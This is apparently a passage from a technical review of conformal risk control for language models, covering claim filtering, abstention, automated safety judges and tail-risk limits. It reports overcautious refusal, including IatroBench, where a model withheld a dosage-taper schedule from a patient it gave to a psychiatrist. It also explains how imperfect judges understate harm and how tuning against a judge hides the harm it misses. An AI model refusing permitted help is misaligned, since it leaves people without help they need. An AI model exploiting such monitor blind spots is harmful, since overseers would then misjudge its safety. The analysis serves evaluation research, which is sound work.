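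Chen and colleagues report that the conditional figure is always at least as high as the unconditional one. This follows from their formula, because both figures have the same numerator and the conditional figure's denominator is never larger. Comparing the conditional figure with 100% is more useful, since the shortfall shows what share of sufficient answers the filter spoiled.

The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and the models had reference texts to work from. At strict targets, every score tested kept few of the true claims. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better, and on the biographies a small model trained to check whether one text implies another did as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation.

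The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the test data. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and tested on another model's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration answers restored the guarantee, but left many more answers blank. The factuality figure alone would not have shown that increase in blank answers.

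None of these counts reflects how important each claim is. An answer can keep nine of its ten claims and lose the one the reader needed. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a test for this problem, in which a language model removes or falsifies the most important piece of information in each answer and the researchers check whether a measure's score changes. Removing that piece cut the average open-ended answer from 29 claims to 20, which suggests that many of an answer's claims can depend on a single fact.

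### Agents that choose their own searches

In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh repeated the experiment in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* with agents that decide after each search whether to search again or stop. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, with the same three collections and split of 30 calibration and 30 test questions. With 30 calibration questions, the 95% target again allowed no calibration failures.

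| GPT-6 Luna | Fully supported without filtering | Answers with any claim left at the 95% target | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.40% | 36.47% | 95.23% |
| Natural Questions | 65.33% | 17.23% | 89.14% |
| TriviaQA | 85.33% | 51.20% | 95.56% |

Filtering clearly improved the surviving answers this time, so blank answers can't explain all of the gain. The results for Llama were similar. Between 21.00% and 60.17% of answers survived, and at least 91% of those were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh didn't run a matched comparison with their earlier system, so the study doesn't show that letting the agent choose its searches caused the improvement.

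The filter still removes many good answers. Out of 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-6 Luna without a filter gives about 81 fully supported answers and 19 with an unsupported claim. With the filter, a user gets about 35 fully supported answers, two with an unsupported claim and 63 blanks. The filter has removed about 17 faulty answers and at least 46 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a faulty answer is than no answer, which the 95% target doesn't reflect.

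### The case for withholding

Supporters of conformal factuality can argue that it works as intended. Mohri and Hashimoto designed it to remove claims that the model can't support, and a system should produce little text on a topic when it has little information about it. A blank answer is also less misleading than a fluent false one, because the reader can see at once that the system hasn't helped and can look elsewhere.

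Blank answers are also easy to count, because anyone with the system's logs can do it, whereas checking whether an answer is supported requires a label. The count can be made every day and for every type of question. A company that publishes the percentage of non-blank answers next to the guarantee hides very little.

This defence works for complete blanks but less well for partly deleted answers, because a reader who sees a recommendation doesn't know that the system has removed the warning that went with it. Showing the deleted claims in grey, marked as unconfirmed, would help, but the guarantee wouldn't cover what readers did with them.

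### Reporting retention

The simplest remedy, which Rehman and Yeh recommend, is to publish the share of claims kept and the share of answers left non-empty alongside the factuality figure. Their own tables show why this is needed. But reporting these shares doesn't change the method, and a buyer still has to decide whether keeping 36% is enough.

Cherian and colleagues instead let the stated probability vary, and their method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. When someone asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer. Their method kept almost all of the answer and gave a 63% probability that everything it kept was correct. Across the health questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were correct.

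The model's weakness then appears in the number users are most likely to look at. A patient might not know what to do with medical advice that has a 63% chance of being error-free, but they couldn't have learned how uncertain the model was from a blank page.

### Controlling error among answered cases

Limiting errors among the answers people receive seems a more direct solution. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* points out that the usual confidence thresholds don't generally do this. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish marginal deployment risk, the expected loss with every unanswered case counted as zero, from selective deployment risk, the average loss per answered case. If a system answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, its marginal risk is 5% and its selective risk is 50%. Conformal factuality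 controls the marginal kind. Bai and Jin note that a system can keep marginal risk low by answering a few comparatively risky cases.

The method controls either kind of risk by giving each new case an e-value. This is a nonnegative number E, calculated from the calibration set so that the expected value of L × E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. For the marginal risk, the system answers only when E is at least 1/α. The loss counts as zero when the system doesn't answer, and αE is at least 1 when it does, so the loss is at most αLE in both cases. The expected loss is therefore at most α.

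For the selective risk, the system considers m new cases together. A standard rule from multiple testing finds the largest k for which at least k cases have an e-value of m/(αk) or more, and the system answers those k. The fewer cases it answers, the stronger the evidence it needs for each. With 100 cases and α = 0.05, answering 50 requires e-values of at least 40, while answering only ten requires at least 200. The marginal rule requires only 20 either way.

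The selective risk is still zero for a batch with no answers, so leaving a whole batch blank helps to meet the target. In a batch of one, the two risks are identical. As batches grow, the selective risk approaches the error rate among answered cases. The method therefore suits a laboratory that screens thousands of compounds at once better than a chatbot that handles one question at a time.

Limiting failures among answered questions also does nothing to make the system answer. In the September study, at most about 74% of GPT-4o-mini's surviving answers to Natural Questions were fully supported at any target, so a 5% limit would probably have produced no answers at all. That result would be less misleading than a 96.43% success rate, but no more useful.

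*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) fixes both the share of cases answered and the risk among them. One threshold determines which cases the system answers, and another determines how long its lists of possible answers are. A hospital could require its system to process 80% of letters and miss at most 10% of the medicines in those letters. If the model is weak, the system compensates with longer lists, which a filter that can only delete claims cannot do.

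### Controlling omissions as well

As a third remedy, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests applying CRC to a loss that penalises abstention as well as error. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the target is α. If c is no more than α, a system that never answers still meets the target. If c is more than α, that system fails, as it should, but the loss isn't monotone and there may be no safe setting, which is the same problem faced by the hospital that wanted to combine missed and wrongly listed medicines.

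Separate limits on errors and omissions are easier to understand. The limit on errors sets the lowest permitted threshold and the limit on omissions sets the highest, and there may be no threshold that satisfies both. The October results suggest when this would happen. Suppose a user wants answers to at least 60% of questions and wants at least 90% of those answers to be fully supported. With GPT-6 Luna, the 92.5% target achieved both on HotpotQA (67.30% answered, 91.50% of those fully supported) and on TriviaQA (64.80% and 91.99%). No target achieved both on Natural Questions, where the 80% target kept 79.27% of answers but only 78.06% of those were fully supported. Llama showed the same pattern. These are experimental averages, not guarantees, but they show that a pair of limits can separate tasks the system can do from one it can't, which the factuality guarantee alone did not do.

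If no threshold passes, recalibrating won't help. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) lists changes that would let a filter keep more, including a stronger language model, a better score and better source documents. If someone first labels what a summary must contain, the same kind of calibration can also limit omissions directly, for example in medical summaries.

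### When silence is harmful

A loss of zero for a blank answer leaves out any harm caused by withholding the answer. A person who receives a blank does something else instead, such as asking a colleague, guessing or giving up. Withholding the answer is harmful when that alternative is worse than the answer would have been.

In medicine, taking no action could often be harmful. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real cases in which doctors had written to a specialist for advice, and had specialists rate the possible actions in each. Advice from 20 language models and four clinical search tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Taking no action at all would have had that potential in 37%. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions.

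If a filter blanked 80% of the answers to such questions at random, and the doctors did nothing after a blank, about 30% of cases (0.8 × 37%) would carry the potential for severe harm even if every remaining answer was perfect. That is a higher rate than for the worst unfiltered model. The assumption about doctors is extreme, because most would use their own judgement or wait for the specialist. But the usual factuality loss rests on the opposite assumption, that a blank never does harm, which is at least as hard to believe.

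*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested cases in which the usual alternative isn't available. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The psychiatrist has retired, a new one can't see the patient for six weeks, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the same question, the model gave a schedule all five times.

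A loss that counted only false or dangerous statements would favour the refusals. Gringras instead scores harm from omissions separately, from 0 for a response that gives the person a workable way forward to 4 for a complete refusal to engage. The scores need careful interpretation because Gringras chose the scenarios to set caution against helpfulness, and the benchmark's own model answer describes a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure. Six of the 60 scenarios are controls in which caution is the right response.

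The loss for a blank should therefore depend on who receives it. A hospital with a pharmacist on duty could reasonably set it close to zero, since a blank only sends the letter to the pharmacist. For a patient with ten days of pills and no doctor, the loss for a blank might have to be higher than the loss for an imperfect answer.

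## Whether automated judgements can stand in for human ones

All four views require labelled calibration cases. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many developers instead use a "judge", a language model that grades other models' outputs. The views differ on whether a judge may supply the loss labels.

On the open-choice view, users may adopt an automated judge's verdict as a loss, as long as they don't mistake it for harm. Severity weights can magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes, since overlooking one severe case can remove 100 units from the calibration total instead of one. If the loss should measure effects on people, a judge is a poor source of labels, because it has only the text of a reply and no record of what the patient did next. Critics of met guarantees can add that in Rehman and Yeh's September factuality tests, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims.

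### A judge that makes harm look rarer

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and the company wants at most 8%. The company uses an automated judge that catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, so the judge flags 60 harmful replies and 18 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 7.8%, which appears to meet the target even though the true rate is 10%.

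Misses and false alarms partly offset each other. With this judge, they cancel out when about 4.8% of replies are harmful. The judge overstates harm below that rate and understates it above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges generally behave this way. This is bad for safety work because it makes the most harmful systems look safer than they are.

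Some judges mostly make the opposite error and flag safe replies as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. At that false-alarm rate (about 14%), a system that gave no harmful replies would still fail an 8% target. A company that calibrated on these labels would also tend to favour replies that refuse without adding anything useful.

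Random labelling errors usually make risk control more cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested this on a method that filters claims about images, with a target risk of 10%. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random reduced the true risk from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern after flipping human preference labels. This happens because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones, so random flips create more false harmful labels than false harmless ones. If 10% of cases are harmful and 15% of all labels flip, the apparent harm rate rises to 22%. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic errors could instead make the threshold too permissive, as they would with the chatbot company's judge.

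### Correcting the reported rate

Let *t* be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true harm rate is θ, the reported rate is

p = tθ + f(1 − θ), which rearranges to θ = (p − f)/(t − f).

For the chatbot, this gives (0.078 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

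To estimate *t* and *f*, the company needs replies with labels from both the judge and people. The judge must flag harmful replies more often than harmless ones, and its error rates must be the same on the labelled replies as on those the company wants to assess. The share of harmful replies can differ between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over other corrections.

When the labelled set is small, making the correction can be worse than not making it. If people label 200 of the chatbot's replies, about 20 will be harmful, and the estimate of *t* uses only those 20. The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error, assuming that the judge can label as many further replies as needed.

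| Method | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 10% ± 4.2 points |
| Judge's rate with the correction formula | 10% ± 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 3.2 points |

The company would do better to ignore this judge than to use it with the formula. Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels by starting from the harm rate in the human-labelled set and adjusting it for chance variation in the sample. If the judge flags a larger share of replies in that set than in the large one, the set probably contains more harm than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels, and for a useless judge it is zero. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) applies this idea to risk control, for users with few labelled cases and many unlabelled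 ones.

With very few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the judge's error rate on missing items from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Error rates that change with the system

If a company measures its judge's error rates once and reuses them to correct the scores of every new model, the corrected scores can be less accurate than the raw ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates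 put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Since the formula divides by this difference, a small value magnifies any error. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for every model and making weaker claims when it is low or varies between models.

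The same problem can arise within a single system when the company tunes it. Suppose the chatbot company blocks every reply its judge flags, then has the same judge label the rest. Of the original 1,000 replies, 922 remain, and 40 of them are harmful. The judge flags none of the 922, so the reported rate is zero, but the true rate is 4.3%. Putting the old values of *t* and *f* into the formula gives a negative rate. A less extreme version will occur whenever the score and the judge miss the same kinds of harm, because tuning removes the harm the judge can detect and leaves the rest. People therefore need to label outputs from the tuned system.

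### A small human set and a large judge set

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction to decide whether a finished system passes a safety target. The test starts by assuming that the system's failure rate is at or above the target, α, and certifies the system only if the data make that implausible. People label a small set of outputs, and the judge labels both that set and a much larger one.

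The method changes the target from α to f + (t − f)α rather than adjusting the judge's reported rate. For the chatbot's judge, a true rate of 8% corresponds to a reported rate of 2% + 0.58 × 8%, or 6.64%. The observed 7.8% is above this limit, so it fails.

The test then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty about *t* and *f*. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 replies. If people label 1,000 replies and find 50 harmful ones, the reported rate must be below about 5.4%. If they label only 100 and find five, it must be below about 3.0%, which is hard to achieve when the judge flags 2% of harmless replies.

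Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using. If a system has a true harm rate of 5%, the target is 8%, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, then by their condition the judge must catch about 86% of harmful replies. Only above that level is the test that uses the judge more likely to certify the system than a test on the human labels alone. The chatbot company's judge catches well under 86%.

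The experiments used small models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, replying to potentially unsafe prompts. The test kept the rate of wrongly certified systems at around the intended 5%. With a good judge, it certified many more safe systems than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better, especially with poor judges, but Feng and colleagues argue that their method has the advantage of showing users how good the judge is. Every practical method did worse than an ideal version given the exact values of *t* and *f*, so a company with a good judge may gain more from extra human labels than from extra judge labels.

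The theory assumes that the outputs are independent draws from one population and that each has a single correct label. The company must also choose its judge using separate data. Although Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control wrongful certification in finite samples, their theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as both sets grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as serious ones often are.

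They also warn that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate, and that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness". If the people who labelled the small set all overlooked the same kind of harm, a judge that also overlooked it would still be rated accurate on the test.

### Machine scores with human loss labels

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a machine's toxicity ratings only as the score for filtering replies. They define the loss using human ratings.

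For each calibration prompt, a language model writes a set of candidate replies. The system keeps those with a machine score below λ, so here a lower λ is more cautious. The loss is the worst human rating among the replies it keeps. Raising λ can only add replies, so it never lowers the loss. At the lowest λ, the system keeps nothing and declines to answer, which counts as a loss of zero.

The method estimates the risk at each λ and adds a safety margin based on the standard error. It then picks the highest λ at which the total is within the target, if every stricter setting also passes. The risk can be the mean loss, but Chen and colleagues focus on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share of cases. Because the loss is based on the worst reply in the set, the system may give the user any reply that passes the filter.

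When a new prompt arrives, the system generates replies until one scores below λ. If half of the replies pass, this takes two attempts on average. Suppose the model writes ten replies and human raters would call one of them toxic. A good machine score ranks that reply as the worst, so a threshold that excludes it keeps the other nine. A poor score might rank it third safest, so excluding it would leave only two. The toxic reply is excluded in both cases, but the average number of attempts rises from about 1.1 to five with the poor score.

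The theorem therefore holds no matter how poorly the machine scores match the human ratings. When the match is poor, the system visibly slows down or declines most prompts, as it would with any poor score.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to provoke toxic text. Llama 2 7B, now an old model, generated 40 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected up to 32 that were fluent and not too similar. They used 60% of the prompts to choose λ and the rest to test it, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

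The "human" ratings of these replies came from Detoxify, an automated toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The machine scores came from three versions of Detoxify, each retrained on a different biased selection of comments. Their rank correlations with the original's scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. The experiment therefore simulates disagreement between people and machines by comparing a classifier with retrained versions of itself.

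In that simulation, as the theory predicts, the risk on the test prompts stayed within the target at all three correlations, and the average number of attempts fell as the correlation rose. The new way of calculating the safety margin was less cautious than two older ones, so it needed fewer attempts. These results support the calibration method and the claim about the number of attempts, but they are not evidence of how closely Detoxify, or any other machine score, matches what people find toxic.

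Repeating the experiment with real raters would be expensive, because the method needs a human rating for every candidate reply to every calibration prompt. With 6,000 prompts and up to 32 replies each, that could mean 192,000 ratings. The guarantee is also approximate and becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows. Chen and colleagues note that it may fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

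### What guarantees for judges certify

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) tries to guarantee the judge's own reliability by limiting the share of wrong verdicts among the cases the judge decides. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web for more information, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person. The uncertainty thresholds come from human-labelled cases.

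*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) considers a judge that picks the reply people would prefer from up to 20 candidates. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the preferred reply with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks a reply if its lead over the others on the shortlist is large enough, and otherwise abstains. Calibration limits the error in this second stage to ε when the preferred reply is on the shortlist. Together, the two stages guarantee that accepted picks match the human choice at a rate of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 81% if α and ε are both 10%.

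The combined guarantee holds only if each prompt has a single best reply and the shortlist is at least as reliable when the judge is confident as it is in general. The experiments support the second condition but can't prove it for new data. The guarantee covers only agreement about which reply is best, so a judge can meet it by picking the reply people dislike least, even if all 20 are dangerous.

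*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives upper limits on how often a safety judge disagrees with the labels it was trained to reproduce. The method makes a very small adjustment to an existing safety model to fit new guidelines, then compresses the adjustment to as few bits as possible. Using fewer bits leaves fewer ways for the judge to fit its training labels by luck, so its error rate on those labels is a better guide to its error rate on new cases. The method needs no separate validation set.

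One technique reduced the description of an adjustment from 576 bits to 80. If a judge got 10% of 5,000 training cases wrong, the paper's formula would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 26% with the longer description and 16% with the shorter one.

A judge can have a low average error rate and still miss many harms. The chatbot company's judge is wrong about only 5.8% of replies, but it misses 40% of the harmful ones. A judge that never flagged anything would be wrong about 10% of replies. The certificate is still useful, because the true harm rate can exceed the reported rate by no more than the judge's error rate. If the company could certify an error rate of at most 6%, its reported rate of 7.8% would imply a true rate of at most 13.8%. That limit applies only while the prompts, the model and its settings stay the same, so the company would have to recalculate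 it after choosing a new λ.

### When the human raters disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule has settled their disagreements. Lamb and colleagues assume that each reply has a fixed correct label, but for many kinds of harm no such label exists.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts.

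The disagreement followed a pattern. One scale, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), measured how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, explaining in an interview that a good reply must say outright that it comes from an AI and not a professional. Another gave only scores of 3 to 5 and thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. If the loss were 1 for any score of 2 or below, the same chatbot would have a risk of at least 92% with the stricter psychiatrist's labels and zero with the more lenient one's. Averaging their scores would produce a standard neither holds. Three raters are too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, but the study shows that more training on the scales might not make raters agree.

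Supporters of automated judges can argue that each one applies a single standard consistently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that a judge's ratings correlated better with individual clinicians' ratings (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). But a judge whose ratings correlate well with clinicians' can still rate everything as less harmful than they do.

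Different automated judges apply different standards. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared 880 automated raters on the same interviews and found that two picked at random disagreed 44% of the time about whether a person should screen positive for depression. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at recognising overt harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. A hospital that writes its own definition of harm may therefore get labels based on the judge's definition instead.

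### When the raters are not the people harmed

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) is a test of harms to disabled people, developed with more than 100 people with disabilities. Four raters with experience of disability labelled 525 replies from three language models. Two raters labelled each reply, and they disagreed on 143 (27%). Raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity and ignoring a relevant disability.

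A fifth rater settled the disagreements, but other rules would have been possible, and the choice makes a large difference to the measured harm.

| Rule for counting a reply as harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Both raters say so | 12.8% |
| Leave out replies on which the raters disagree | 17.5% |
| A fifth rater decides when they disagree | 23.6% |
| Either rater says so | 40.0% |

With a target of 20%, the same replies would pass under two of these rules and fail under the other two. The statistical guarantee would be valid under any of the four, as long as the company used the same rule throughout.

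A majority vote among the general public would probably miss many of these harms. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of people have a significant disability. If disabled people always recognised a certain harm and nobody else did, a random panel of five people would vote to record it about 3% of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found that majority votes discard some of what smaller groups of raters consider unsafe.

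Groups also differ in how harmful they find the same sort of content. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (safe) to 4 (unsafe). The average was 0.77 among white raters and 1.2 among Black raters. Rescaled to a loss between 0 and 1, these averages are about 0.19 and 0.30, so the images would meet a target of 0.25 if white raters labelled them but not if Black raters did.

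Recruiting a demographically balanced panel is only a partial answer. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. But all the measured demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Knowing who the raters are may help researchers detect a shift in the average rating, but not predict what any one rater will find harmful.

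*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends consulting the affected communities and, where appropriate, keeping their disagreements in the data. CRC can accommodate this because it can control several losses at once. If a company defines one loss for each group of raters, each group has its own guarantee, and nobody has to average incompatible standards. This requires more labels, and some groups' targets may be out of reach at any setting. In the psychiatrists' case, a stricter threshold would do little for the psychiatrist who wanted an explicit statement that the reply came from an AI, but the company could add that statement.

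Even the people affected can't always label a harm when it happens. Kim and colleagues describe a user with agoraphobia who asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors. The model's thorough list looks like a good answer but may make the user's fear worse. If the user rated the reply immediately, the loss could well be zero.

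## Whether an average can certify rare, serious harm

Even if everyone agreed on the loss labels, we could learn very little about the worst cases from a limit on the average loss. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a severe condition, every miss has a loss of 1, and the hospital limits the average loss to 5%. Missing every severe case adds only one percentage point to the average, so a system could do that, miss 4% of the other patients, and still stay within the limit.

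If a group makes up a share π of all cases and the average miss rate is at most α, the miss rate within the group is at most α/π. With a 5% target, that limit is 10% for a group that makes up half of all cases and 50% for a group that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 5% or less, the target sets no limit. This is why Rafe and Das's first targets did not limit the miss rate among the 0.3% of drivers who died.

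To ensure that the system misses at most 5% of severe cases, a hospital would need to lower its target for the average to 0.05% or less. CRC would then require at least 1,999 calibration cases before it could choose anything but its most cautious setting.

### Groups that do worse than the average

An overall guarantee often fails for the patients most at risk. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a screening test whose prediction sets met their 90% target overall. The sets contained the true label for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 and over, who have the highest risk of heart disease. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to 90% in every group, but it also raised the share of the oldest group passed to a clinician from 59% to 71% and gave 9.5% of the youngest group an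 empty set.

Separate calibration can also make forecasts less reliable. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, each a band meant to contain a patient's future test results. For patients with the most severe dementia ratings, a single overall band with a 90% target succeeded 82.5% of the time, while a band calibrated on those patients alone succeeded 77.5% of the time. For people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, separate calibration reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 55.6%.

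Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. The overall band is too narrow for patients whose results are unusually hard to predict, and more data won't widen it. Calibrating each group separately solves that problem but leaves very few patients in each group. With nine patients, even a band wide enough for all nine has only a 90% chance of covering a tenth patient, so it can't meet a 95% target. The standard rule would make the band infinitely wide, which the researchers considered useless to a clinician. By pooling more data and setting a minimum width, they raised the success rate for the severe dementia group to 90%, with bands about twice as wide as the overall one.

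They report that high-risk groups fell short in 57 of 68 checks. Their abstract attributes all 57 failures to the overall band, but in their table that band is within a percentage point of its 95% target, or above it, for eight of nine groups in one dataset. The 57 therefore seem to include failures of separate calibration.

### Controlling the average over the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) replaces the average over all cases with the average over the worst ones. Suppose that among ten of the hospital's letters, three have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the other seven have a loss of zero. The mean is 0.16. The CVaR for the worst 20% is the mean of the two largest losses, 0.7. A system with a loss of 0.16 on every letter would have the same mean but a CVaR of only 0.16.

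*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) shows how to limit CVaR without assuming a shape for the loss distribution. The method sorts the calibration losses and calculates what share of future cases could be worse than each one, at a chosen confidence level. In the simplest version, with 100 calibration cases, the user can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of future cases will have a loss above the largest one observed. The data don't limit how bad those cases are, so the method assigns them the maximum possible loss.

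This makes limits on the tail looser than limits on the mean. If all 100 calibration losses are zero and the maximum is 1, the limit on the mean is 0.03, so about 3% of cases could still have the maximum loss. Those cases would make up more than half of the worst 5%, so the limit on the CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.59. In a test on photographs from MS-COCO, an older method designed for means gave the best limit on the mean loss, 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. The approach of Snell and colleagues gave 0.088. For CVaR, their best limit was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207.

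With this method, one calculation bounds many summaries of the losses at once, so a regulator could later ask for a different summary. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to choosing prompts for language models.

Newer methods waste less of the data. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses the sorted calibration losses to divide the possible losses into intervals. Every way of distributing a batch of future losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method calculates the risk for each arrangement, counting every loss as the highest value in its interval, and finds the level that the risk doesn't exceed in 90% of the arrangements.

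They tested this with 200 calibration cases and batches of 500 future cases, aiming to keep the CVaR for the worst 20% at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence. On MS-COCO, the older methods met the target in every trial but listed about seven objects per photograph. The new method met it in 95.9% of trials and listed 3.3. The large-sample method that Chen, Shen and colleagues had used with toxicity ratings met it in 84.1% of trials, below the required 90%.

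### CVaR within conformal risk control

These methods all give high-probability guarantees. Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open whether CRC's guarantee in expectation could extend to CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training* gives a method based on a known formula, in which CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (mean amount by which losses exceed t) / (share of cases in the tail).

With t = 0.2, two of the ten letters have losses above t, by 0.2 and 0.8, so the mean excess over all ten is 0.1. Dividing this by the tail fraction, also 0.2, and adding t gives 0.7, the CVaR. No other t gives a smaller result, so a user can fix t in advance and any limit on the result will also hold for the CVaR. With t fixed, the formula is an ordinary average of transformed losses, which the usual CRC rule can control.

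For the average of the worst 5% of losses, with t = 0, the transformation turns a loss of 1 into 20, so CRC must allow for a loss of 20 on the new case. With a target of 0.10, the user needs at least 199 calibration cases, compared with nine for the mean loss.

The paper tests this on a battery that buys and sells electricity using price forecasts, where λ scales the size of the trades. With the same limit on tail losses, the average gain was 35.6 when the tail was the worst 10% of cases, 21.5 for the worst 5%, and 9.0 for the worst 1%. Training the forecasting model to account for the later calibration increased average profit by 7–23%.

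The tail losses stayed within the target on average, but the method needs a maximum possible loss. The researchers chose theirs because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) warn in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the largest loss in the calibration data is not a valid maximum. Assuming that future losses will stay below a maximum based on past data is especially problematic for a guarantee about extreme events, since a market crash could cause a larger loss than any in the data.

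### When conditions change

A fixed calibration set can't protect a hospital or company whose users start behaving differently. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead adjust λ after every case. They use the same formula for CVaR but update t as losses arrive. The system becomes more cautious when the transformed loss is above the target and a little less cautious when it is below.

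Suppose the tail is the worst 15%, the target is 0.1 and t is 0.05. A case with no loss has a transformed loss of 0.05, which is 0.05 below the target. A case with a loss of 0.5 has a transformed loss of 0.05 + 0.45/0.15 = 3.05, which is 2.95 above the target. With t held fixed, it would take 59 cases with no loss to offset the added caution after one case with a loss of 0.5.

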